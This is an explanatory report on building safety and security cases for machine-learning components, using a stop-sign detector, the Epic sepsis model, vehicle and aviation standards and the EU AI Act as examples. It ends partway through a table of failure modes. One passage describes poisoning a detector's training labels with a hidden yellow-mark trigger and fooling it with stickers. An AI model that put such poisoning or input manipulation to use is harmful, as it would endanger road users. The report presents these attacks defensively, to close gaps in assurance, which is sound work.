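# Assurance evidence for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

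## Learned components, safety cases and security cases

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Engineers use them for tasks that people can do but cannot specify as rules, such as recognising a road sign in a camera image or a tumour in a scan. If an error could injure someone, the developer usually has to show that the system is safe enough before it enters service. In many industries the developer does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A security case is the same kind of argument about a system's resistance to deliberate attack.

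Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. Learned components are a problem for the established methods of building these cases, because those methods assume software that one person wrote and another can read.

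### From labelled images to a working detector

A vehicle might have a camera, a detector that finds stop signs in the camera's images, and software that decides when to brake. To make the detector, a developer first collects road images. A person then draws a box around each object and labels the box with a class, such as "stop sign". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels among the causes of poor detectors.

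Paterson and colleagues describe the next step, supervised learning, in general terms. The training set is a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its label. An unknown function f is assumed to link them, so that y = f(x), and training is a search for a second function h that approximates f. For a detector, h is usually a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output is from its label, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights w to make the average loss small:

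L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training minimizes average error, so it can leave a detector unreliable in rare but dangerous conditions. For example, if one training image in a thousand shows a stop sign in thick fog, failing on all of them adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the detector's overall error rate, so training does little to make it handle fog.

During training, the developer checks progress on validation data, often a sample of the training data, and then measures the finished model on independent test data. The aim is generalisation, meaning good performance on images not used in training. Deploying the model to the vehicle's own computer can change it. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the vehicle needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision. The deployed model may therefore perform worse than it did in the laboratory.

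### Why there is no specification to check against

With conventional software, a reviewer can trace a written requirement through the design to the code that implements it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why reviewers can't do this with learned components. Nobody can write out the correct output for every possible image, and if they could, a programmer could probably implement the function without machine learning. The written requirement therefore stays at the level of "identify stop signs", and the training data becomes the real specification.

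The National Academies reach the same conclusion and add that such a specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. But Adelard notes that a learned model's output is often an erratic function of its input, so a pass on two similar test images is weak evidence about a third image between them. The assumption may hold well enough for a given detector, but someone has to argue for it with evidence about that detector.

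Repairing a learned component also differs from repairing ordinary code. A programmer can correct the faulty lines and retest what depends on them, but a developer who finds that the detector misses faded signs has to change the data or the model and train again, which can alter the output on every other image too. Adelard considers the effect of such a change unpredictable for all but the simplest models. It therefore recommends treating a learned component's failures as random for practical purposes, even though a fixed model's failures are in principle systematic. A developer can hope to support only a statement about how often the component fails and under what conditions.

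However, ordinary code loads the weights and runs the network, and reviewers can check that code line by line. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) analysed the source code of YOLO, a widely used open-source detector, and found memory leaks and unchecked operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights. Conventional tools catch such faults, and the missing specification is a problem only for the weights.

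### The stop-sign detector and its errors

Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as their worked example, and its layout is typical of automated driving. Preprocessing software evens out the light in each camera frame, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. Conceptually, the detector then draws boxes around objects and assigns a class to each box. Its results go to an object database, which combines them with information from other sensors and tracks where each object is. The decision software reads the database and commands the brakes, accelerator and steering. The camera delivers many frames as the vehicle approaches a sign, so the system has several chances to find it.

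If the detector misses the sign in too many frames, the vehicle may enter the junction at speed and collide with crossing traffic. Confusing a stop sign with a give-way sign can have a similar result.

A false detection, perhaps triggered by a tree or an advertising board, can make the vehicle stop for no visible reason. The driver behind may run into it or swerve out to overtake.

Placing a sign in the wrong position is a subtler error, because the sign is real. Paterson and colleagues describe a motorway junction where a sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway. If the detector places that sign on the main carriageway, the vehicle may stop abruptly in fast traffic.

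Any of this can happen while the camera, computer and code all work as designed, if the detector is not good enough for the scene in front of it. Safety engineers call this shortfall a functional insufficiency. Developers can sometimes reduce the danger by tuning a system to err on the safe side. Adelard gives the example of facial recognition at a locked door, where a bias towards refusing entry makes most errors harmless. This does not work for a stop-sign detector, because unnecessary braking is dangerous too, so Paterson and colleagues set a separate numerical limit for each of the three errors.

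### Hazards, risk and the hazard log

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Glossary* (Iddir, 2019) takes both definitions from IEC 61511, an international safety standard. For the vehicle, one hazard is entering a junction without stopping. The missed sign is one cause of this hazard, alongside others such as worn brakes.

A safety function is something the system must do to keep risk at an accepted level, in this case halting at stop signs. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the general standard for electronic safety systems, describes two kinds of requirement for a safety function. The function requirement comes from the hazard analysis and covers what the system does. The integrity requirement comes from the risk assessment and covers how likely the system is to do it satisfactorily. According to Schneider Electric's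 safety terminology, IEC 61508 has four integrity levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional standards of this family have mostly not dealt with the distinctive features of machine learning. Adelard is doubtful about future standards too, because good practice in conventional development removes faults at each step, and a developer cannot find and remove faults in a model's weights that way.

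The hazard log is the maintained record of a system's hazards, with their causes, controls, evidence and status. Each row is a hazard entry, such as "Vehicle enters junction without stopping". The safety case has to account for every cause listed in an entry.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues break a case into three elements. A claim is an assertion about the system that can be true or false, evidence is the material that justifies it, and an argument links the two. For the detector, a minimal example might run:

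- Claim: within its operating domain, the detector reports stop signs on the vehicle's path early enough for the vehicle to halt.
- Argument: the test images represent the weather, light and distances of that domain, and the developers never had access to them, so performance in the test is a fair guide to performance on the road.
- Evidence: the test results for the deployed model, with the record of how the test team collected the images.

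The operating domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system may be used. Standards call it the operational design domain. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the part of a safety case most likely to fail. If the test team photographed signs only in dry weather, the results are still accurate but do not support a claim that includes rain.

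A real case has many layers of claims, and engineers usually draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. Rectangles represent claims, called goals; parallelograms represent strategies, which explain how lower goals support a higher one; and circles represent solutions, which refer to items of evidence. Other symbols represent context, assumptions and justifications. In the example above, the operating domain would be context, and the vehicle's braking distance in the wet might be an assumption.

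The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simpler relative of GSN. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases, mandates no notation and sets no requirements on the quality of a case's content (iTeh Standards, *Systems and software engineering*, 2022). The SCSC group also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. A reviewer still has to judge each step of the argument.

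### What a security case adds

An attacker can look for images that a detector handles badly and then produce them, whereas fog is equally common however well the detector handles it. A security analyst therefore starts by stating the adversary's access, skill and aims. The analyst also identifies assets, which are the things worth protecting, and attack paths, which are the routes by which the adversary could reach an asset. For the detector, the assets include the training images, the labels, the weights and the camera feed, as well as the vehicle's ability to stop.

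An attacker who can alter training images or labels (data poisoning) can change the model's behaviour, and one who controls the update channel could replace the weights. Other attacks need no access to the vehicle or its developer. The National Academies report that stickers and similar modifications have fooled vision systems in the real world, and Bloomfield and colleagues mention a cruder attack, covering the stop sign.

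Any of these can defeat the three-line safety argument above. Testing on images of ordinary weather and light does not show whether a sticker designed to fool this particular detector would work. For the same reason, Bloomfield and colleagues think a record of trouble-free test driving is unlikely to be enough by itself, especially when security threats are considered. They hold that an insecure system is not safe, and want security work at every stage of development.

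### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives developers a sequence for building the safety case of a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run in parallel with development. The examples in the right-hand column come from Paterson and colleagues, whose detector is an illustration, not a product.

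| Stage | What the team does | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component, whatever technology it uses | Narrows "obey all traffic signs" to requirements on misses, false detections and position |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into quantities it can measure on a model, covering both performance and robustness to changing conditions | Turns position error in metres into overlap between the predicted box and the true box |
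| 3. Data | Sets requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, then gathers separate development, internal test and verification data | Removes irrelevant German signs from images meant for a vehicle on UK roads |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, logs the design decisions and selects one using the internal test data | Starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck, then weighs misses against false detections |
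| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model independently of its developers, with mathematical proof where feasible | Adds hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model with the real hardware, checks earlier assumptions and plans monitoring | Repeats verification on the vehicle's computer |

Each stage ends with a GSN template that the team fills in with its own claims and evidence. The top claim is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. This claim comes with an explicit assumption that the wider safety process identified those requirements correctly. If that process overlooked a hazard, the vehicle could still be dangerous even if the case for the detector had no flaws.

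Results at one stage can also send the team back to an earlier one. A failure in fog at stage 5, for example, may mean the team needs more data or a different requirement. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a prostate-cancer diagnosis system revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

Published applications include a satellite wildfire alert, an emergency braking system for pedestrians and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. On its web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy promises assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected". Paterson and colleagues more cautiously report "some evidence of applicability". Their caution seems right, because these cases show that teams can work through the process and produce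 an argument, but not that the resulting systems cause less harm. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise metrics for the requirements and how to justify the data properties on safety grounds.

The method of Hawkins and colleagues has a "primary focus on off-line supervised learning". Supervised means that the training data is labelled, and offline means that learning stops before the component enters service. Adelard notes that the case for a component that keeps learning on the road would have to show that every possible later change is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. Generative systems such as large language models are also outside the main focus of Paterson and colleagues.

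Despite this focus, Hawkins and colleagues expected that their guidance, particularly on requirements and data, could still benefit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The sepsis tool is a reinforcement-learning system. However, Imrie and colleagues found that AMLAS does not directly apply to such components, and in 2025 they published an adaptation, AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages and the four data properties, and leaves scoping unchanged. But a reinforcement learner generates its data by acting, usually in a simulator, so AMLAS-RL replaces fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification.

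The original AMLAS method clearly applies to a stop-sign detector trained once on labelled images, but it covers only the learned component and supplies templates only for a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without system-level safety standards, because the safety requirements that enter stage 1, including the acceptable level of risk, have to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle.

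## Deciding what the safety and security cases must cover

A vehicle may contain several learned components, and not all of them can cause harm. The developer has to decide which ones belong in the safety and security cases before anyone writes a hazard entry. To decide, the developer can trace what would happen in the rest of the system if a component's output were missing, wrong, late or chosen by an attacker. If any of these could lead to harm, the component needs a claim in the case and an entry in the hazard log. This test is more reliable than excluding a component because it "only advises" or because a supplier built it.

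### Following a bad output to harm

If the stop-sign detector misses a sign, the vehicle can enter a junction at speed, and a false or misplaced detection can make it brake in front of other traffic. Late detections are easier to overlook because accuracy tests on single images do not measure delay. An illustrative vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 5 m/s² needs v²/2a = 19.3 metres to stop. If the detector reports the sign 25 metres before the line, the vehicle stops in time. If the report comes half a second later, the vehicle has travelled another 6.9 metres and crosses the line at about 13 km/h, even though the detector found the sign and classified it correctly.

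An attacker who can choose the output can make the system miss a road sign at a busy junction or report a false one on a motorway. A low average error rate does not protect against this, because the attacker chooses where and when the errors occur.

The test is whether harm is reachable, however unlikely. The team later uses likelihood and severity to decide how much evidence the component needs. The test works best if the team leaves out existing safeguards on the first pass. For example, the emergency brake may stop the vehicle before it hits crossing traffic, but that is a claim about the brake, and the case has to support it like any other claim.

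The team also has to trace the output to every program that uses it, because the braking software may not be the only program that reads the object database. If the vehicle uploads its detections to a shared map, for example, a wrong detection can affect vehicles whose own cameras never saw the sign. A component can also cause harm when its output isn't dangerous. A music recommendation model running on the detector's computer might take so much processor time that stop-sign detections arrive late. Conventional partitioning between programs solves that problem, so the safety and security cases don't need to make a claim about the music model's accuracy.

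A test this broad will bring in many components. EU legislators worried about similar breadth in their own rules. According to Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, the Act's old definition of "safety component" risked classing more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. The same concern would apply here if every component in a case needed a full set of evidence, but the amount of evidence can vary. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. A component with a remote path to minor harm may need only a short entry and one modest claim. If the team leaves it out, nobody records why that was acceptable or notices when the reason no longer holds.

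ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a related rule. Its guidance applies wherever a team can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to AI, whether the AI performs the function or acts as a safety mechanism. This boundary is sensible, but it works only after someone has looked for the requirements, and one way to find them is by tracing how the AI's output could lead to harm.

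### Causes of harm and the standards that cover them

Once a component is in scope, the team needs to know which standard deals with each possible cause of a bad output. Five documents matter for a vehicle:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles, meaning hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards from functional insufficiencies when nothing has broken.
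- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for vehicles.
- IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard from which many industries derive their own.
- ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI.

| Cause of the bad output | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | IEC 61508 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault, such as a corrupted memory cell | Yes | No, leaves it to ISO 26262 | No | Yes | Yes, for AI elements |
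| Coding error, such as a bug in the program that loads the weights | Yes | No, leaves it to ISO 26262 | Only as a weakness that an attacker could exploit | Yes | Yes, for AI elements |
| Functional insufficiency, such as missing signs in fog | No | Yes, where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings | No | No specific method | Yes |
| Bad training data, such as wrong labels | No specific method | Partly, as a source of insufficiency | No | No specific method | Yes |
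| Poisoned training data | No | No, excludes deliberate attack | In principle, but without methods specific to models | Brings foreseeable malicious acts into the hazard analysis, leaves methods to security standards | Scope does not name attacks |
| Manipulated input, such as a sticker on the sign | No | No, excludes deliberate attack | In principle, but without methods specific to models | As for poisoned data | Scope does not name attacks |

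A "yes" in the table means that the standard addresses the cause, not that it supplies a finished solution. ISO acknowledges that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements to make the risk acceptably low in every case. The standard instead focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

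ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on situational awareness that a system derives from sensors and algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, which falls outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800. A team that relied only on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 could address faults in the unit but would have no method for dealing with a fault-free unit that had learned to request too much torque.

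### Cells that stay empty when nobody owns the model

The two rows on attack are the weakest in the table. A company can follow every standard listed and still leave them empty, because each team can reasonably believe that another team is dealing with the model.

As an illustration, suppose someone at a labelling contractor alters 200 of 100,000 training images so that stop signs with a small yellow mark are labelled "advertising board". The cybersecurity team's inventory covers the vehicle's computers, its networks and the update server, but not the contractor, because the team regards training data as a matter for the safety engineers. The safety engineers check the labels, but they are looking for honest mistakes. If they inspect a random sample of 500 images, there is about a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) that it contains none of the altered ones. If it does contain one, they correct the label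 but have no reason to ask whether someone changed it deliberately, because the standard they are working to excludes deliberate attack.

Both cases can also omit a sticker on a real sign, but for a different reason. The sticker changes nothing in the vehicle, so the camera, network messages and software are all authentic, and a security team looking for intrusions finds nothing to protect. The team working to ISO 21448 would study a sign partly covered by dirt, but it excludes the sticker because someone put it there on purpose.

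Bad data can also be left uncovered. A functional safety team may check that the weights in the vehicle exactly match those the developers delivered, and conclude that the component is free of faults. That leaves the quality of the data to developers who may never have worked to a safety standard.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces this division to the history of the two fields. Safety work aims to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to protect the system from people who would exploit it. Funding is divided the same way. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries, and the US defence research agency DARPA paid for that work under a separate programme.

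There is also a mathematical reason why one team's evidence cannot stand in for the other's. As Qi and colleagues describe it, many safety problems amount to minimising risk over a fairly stable natural distribution of inputs, whereas security problems are games against an opponent who adapts. In the notation of the training loss, a simple version of the two aims is:

Safety: minimise over w the average of ℓ(h_w(x), y)

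Security: minimise over w the average of max_δ ℓ(h_w(x + δ), y)

Here δ is any change the attacker can make to the input x. A test on ordinary images estimates only the quantity in the top line, not the maximum in the bottom one. But Qi and colleagues point out that a security failure can start a chain of events that ends in a safety failure. A collision caused by an attacker's sticker belongs in the hazard log, whichever team should have prevented it.

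A practical remedy is to write a person's name in every cell that applies to the component. "The security team" is not precise enough, because the gap arises when two teams have different ideas of what that phrase includes. For the stop-sign detector, someone has to be responsible for attacks through the labelling contractor, and someone has to be responsible for objects placed in front of the camera. The model should also appear in both the safety team's component list and the security team's asset list.

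### "Advisory only" and "a human decides"

Developers can avoid this work if they have a good reason to exclude the component. The most appealing reason is that the component only gives advice and a person makes the decision. The strongest version of this argument is that missing or wrong advice leaves the person no worse off than before the component existed. For example, a doctor who receives no alert still examines the patient.

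The use of the Epic sepsis model in hospitals was a test of this argument. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software, built the model to compute a risk score from a patient's record and alert staff when the score is high. Nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although independent researchers had published little about how well it worked.

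Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two thirds. An advisory model can help most when clinicians have not already acted, but this one flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

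For the scope test, the missing output is the most troubling result, because a clinician can question an alert but cannot question one that never appears. The claim that a missed case leaves the patient no worse off depends on staff looking for sepsis as carefully as they did before the hospital installed the model. They might do so, but this needs evidence. False alerts make the claim harder to support, since staff who find seven false alarms for each real case may start to ignore alerts. The study shows that a hospital could not tell from the label "advisory" whether the model's advice was good enough to rely on. It does not show that the model harmed patients, because it covered one health system and measured predictions rather than deaths.

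In aviation, EASA similarly warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, clear responsibility, suitable alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover. EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. If the stop-sign detector missed a sign, a driver who had had nothing to do for an hour would have to notice and brake within a second or two. The developer can put a warning in the manual, but IEC 61508 ranks information for users last among its three steps of risk reduction, after safe design and protective devices.

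A component that only gives advice can justify a lighter case, though the case may still have to cover it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Aviation assigns software a design assurance level (DAL) from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The network received level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. Collins still had to describe the network's operating conditions, its training data and process, and the test results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not relax the requirements of level D just because the network was a small part of a larger system. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial, so the FAA might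 treat more consequential advice differently.

Having a human make the final decision can sometimes justify leaving a component out of the cases. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA accepts that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer who uses a model to draft a stress calculation, and then repeats the calculation by an approved method, is not relying on the model. This condition is hard to meet, because the person must check every output and needs information from other sources, enough time and the skill to find an error.

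US medical law contains a comparable condition. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if, among other requirements, it lets a health professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on that recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert as an example of a device. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation. New guidance cannot remove the independent-review condition because it is in the statute.

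### "Bought in" and "runs off-board"

When a company buys a model from a supplier, it can't see the data and design decisions behind the model, but the hazard is the same. A vehicle that misses a stop sign is equally dangerous whoever trained the detector. The team therefore has to obtain its evidence differently, which is usually harder.

The Epic model was a bought-in component too. Epic had reported an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A supplier's figure can be accurate for the supplier's patients and definitions but wrong for the buyer's. A buyer who has no access to the training data needs at least to test the model on its own cases before relying on it.

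A contract can secure some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amended EU rules. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the third parties that supply its models or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The duty does not apply to anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A developer that builds a detector on YOLO, the open-source program in which Bloomfield and colleagues found faults, would therefore have to produce the missing evidence itself. If it cannot, it should choose a different component or limit what the system does with the output.

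Running off-board is a weaker reason to exclude a model. Suppose a roadside camera detects stop signs or pedestrians and sends the results to passing vehicles. The model runs outside the vehicle, but its errors still reach it, and the radio link adds ways for the output to be late, missing or forged. ISO/PAS 8800 makes a useful distinction between the development of an off-board AI element, which is outside its scope, and the vehicle's interaction with that element, which is in scope if it can affect safety directly or indirectly. Its example of a direct effect is object detection by external equipment, and its example of an indirect effect is monitoring of vehicles in the field.

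The vehicle's case must state the assumptions made about the off-board model and what the vehicle does when one fails. Someone else has to build a case for the model itself. ISO suggests domain-specific guidance for that work, and allows developers to use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference where no such guidance exists. The security case may need to give the off-board model more attention than a model inside a vehicle, because an attacker who takes over a shared service can reach every vehicle that uses it.

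### Letting conventional protection carry the safety claim

The best argument for excluding a learned component from the safety case is that something else makes its dangerous errors harmless. For example, a learned controller might adjust the fuel supply to a furnace to save energy, while a separate temperature switch cuts off the fuel at a fixed limit. If the switch works, the furnace cannot overheat, however badly the controller behaves. The safety claim is then about the switch, which engineers know how to specify, test and certify.

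The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. It also gives reasons to prefer this arrangement. Engineers have well-established knowledge of how to avoid systematic failures in conventional systems, and some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, so conventional protection may be the only permitted option in some industries. Where conventional protection is feasible, it is usually better than trying to prove that a neural network is reliable.

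The arrangement can still hide a dependence on the model. Suppose the controller demands a dangerous temperature D times a year and the switch fails to act on a fraction P of those demands. The expected number of overheating events per year is:

H = D × P

For illustration, if the controller makes D = 12 dangerous demands a year and the switch fails on each with probability P = 0.01, the furnace overheats 0.12 times a year, or about once in eight years. If a retrained controller makes dangerous demands ten times as often, the furnace overheats 1.2 times a year, even though the switch is unchanged. A team that uses D = 12 in its safety case is therefore making a claim about the learned component.

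IEC 61508 offers a way out of this dependence. For protection that must act often or continuously, the standard sets a limit on how frequently the protection itself may fail dangerously, in failures per hour. The designer can then assume the worst, a controller that always asks for too much heat, and choose protection good enough for that assumption. Several other conditions have to hold before the learned component can leave the safety argument:

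- The protection catches every dangerous output that the scope test found, including silence and delay.
- The system has a safe state and can reach it in time.
- The protection does not depend on the model's output or share its blind spots. Proving this independence is a task in its own right, which the section on monitors, second channels and fallbacks takes up.
- Its integrity level matches the whole risk, with no credit for the model usually being right.
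- An attacker who controls the model cannot also disable or mislead the protection.
- Unnecessary interventions do not create a new hazard.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the hazard entry stays in the log, with the protection recorded as the control. If someone later raises the temperature limit or removes the switch, the entry shows that the learned controller is back in scope.

The stop-sign detector cannot meet the conditions. To catch a missed sign, the protection would have to detect the sign itself, which is the task that engineers could not write down as rules. A stored map of sign positions could help, but it would not include a temporary sign put up that morning. An emergency brake reacts to crossing traffic and may act too late. Braking whenever there is doubt is also dangerous, so the vehicle has no simple safe state at 50 km/h. The AI engine controller in ISO's example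 is more likely to meet the conditions, because a fixed torque limit may be enough to contain its errors. The safety and security cases must therefore both cover the detector, with an entry for each kind of bad output and a named owner for each cause in the table.

### Standards still in progress

Industries outside road transport have less to draw on, and much of the relevant material is still in draft. TR 5469 applies across industries, but it is a report that describes properties, risks and methods. It discusses malicious inputs and the protection of data and model parameters, which the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not name. A successor with more formal status, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing it, and its scope includes general considerations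 on how security threats affect safety. The Serbian standards catalogue lists Part 3 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, already has the status "to be revised".

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began with a review of existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Bezzecchi and colleagues report its conclusion that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, and give test coverage as an example. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

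SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill the gap. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only offline supervised learning and only components at DAL C or below. A developer cannot use it for a component that the hazard assessment places at level A or B. Such a component is out of scope because its hazard is too serious for the available method, which is a reason to include it in the safety case.

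The draft also leaves out information security and human factors. A team that followed it exactly would have empty cells for poisoned data and manipulated input, and no guidance on whether a pilot can realistically catch the model's errors. Separate groups are working on both subjects. The main standard was targeted for June 2026, but in October 2026 the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The reports on information security and human factors were also drafts with that target.

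EASA is writing regulation in parallel, and on 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA presents these as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and as a framework that it could later extend to other parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for particular aviation domains. EASA's list of recent work, prepared for its September 2026 conference paper, includes the first proposal and a new draft of its technical guidance, dated 3 June 2026, but no second proposal. A developer of airborne equipment therefore has drafts to work from and should agree the scope of its case with the regulator early. The FAA already handles such projects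 individually, as it did for the altitude adviser.

### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and an AI system built into a product can fall into that group if it is a "safety component". The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning may endanger the health and safety of persons or property, or if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to them.

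Under recital 7, the provider determines the intended purpose. Under a new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. On its own, this would let a provider exclude the AI engine controller by describing it as a performance optimiser. Article 6(1b) prevents most such exclusions, because a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component despite the list.

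The legal test is still narrower than tracing every bad output to the harm it could cause. Its second route applies to "failure or malfunctioning", and vehicle engineers distinguish malfunctions from functional insufficiencies. If a detector works exactly as designed but misses a faded sign, it has failed in the everyday sense, but a provider might argue that it has not malfunctioned. Regulators may well reject that argument. A safety team has no reason to wait for the question to be settled, because the missed sign can cause the same collision under either reading.

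Under Recital 55 of the original Act, which concerns critical infrastructure, components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components. This makes sense for a tool that scans office email, but less so for a learned filter that blocks suspicious messages on a water treatment plant's control network. If the filter blocks a genuine command to close a chemical valve, people could be hurt. The amended definition's wording on failure appears to include such a filter, and a recital can guide the interpretation of a law's articles but cannot override them. Whatever its legal class, the filter can lead to harm, so under the scope test it belongs in the plant's safety case as well as its security case.

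The amendment also links the Act to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets the conditions in its Article 12(1) counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the supporting standards were late. According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems embedded as safety components in products under EU sectoral law. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the new provisions of Article 6 as well.

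How the Act's duties apply also depends on the product's sector. Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so the Act applies to them alongside the medical device rules. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where equivalent sectoral rules allow it to limit particular duties. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in those products, and under recital 27 sectoral laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". A manufacturer of the stop-sign detector will therefore meet most of these requirements through vehicle regulations, at a date that depends on those regulations, although the hazard exists from the vehicle's first day on the road.

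## Failure modes and how to write the hazard entry

The stop-sign detector needs a hazard log entry for each failure mode that could lead to harm. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component's output can be wrong, missing or late. It helps to sort failure modes by their effect on the output and look for causes afterwards, because the braking software responds to the output regardless of its cause. Fog, a wrong label and a sticker can each make the detector miss a sign, so a list sorted by cause would describe the same failure to stop at the junction three times.

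### Seven failure modes and their causes

| Failure mode | How it shows on the road | Causes to check first |
|---|---|---|
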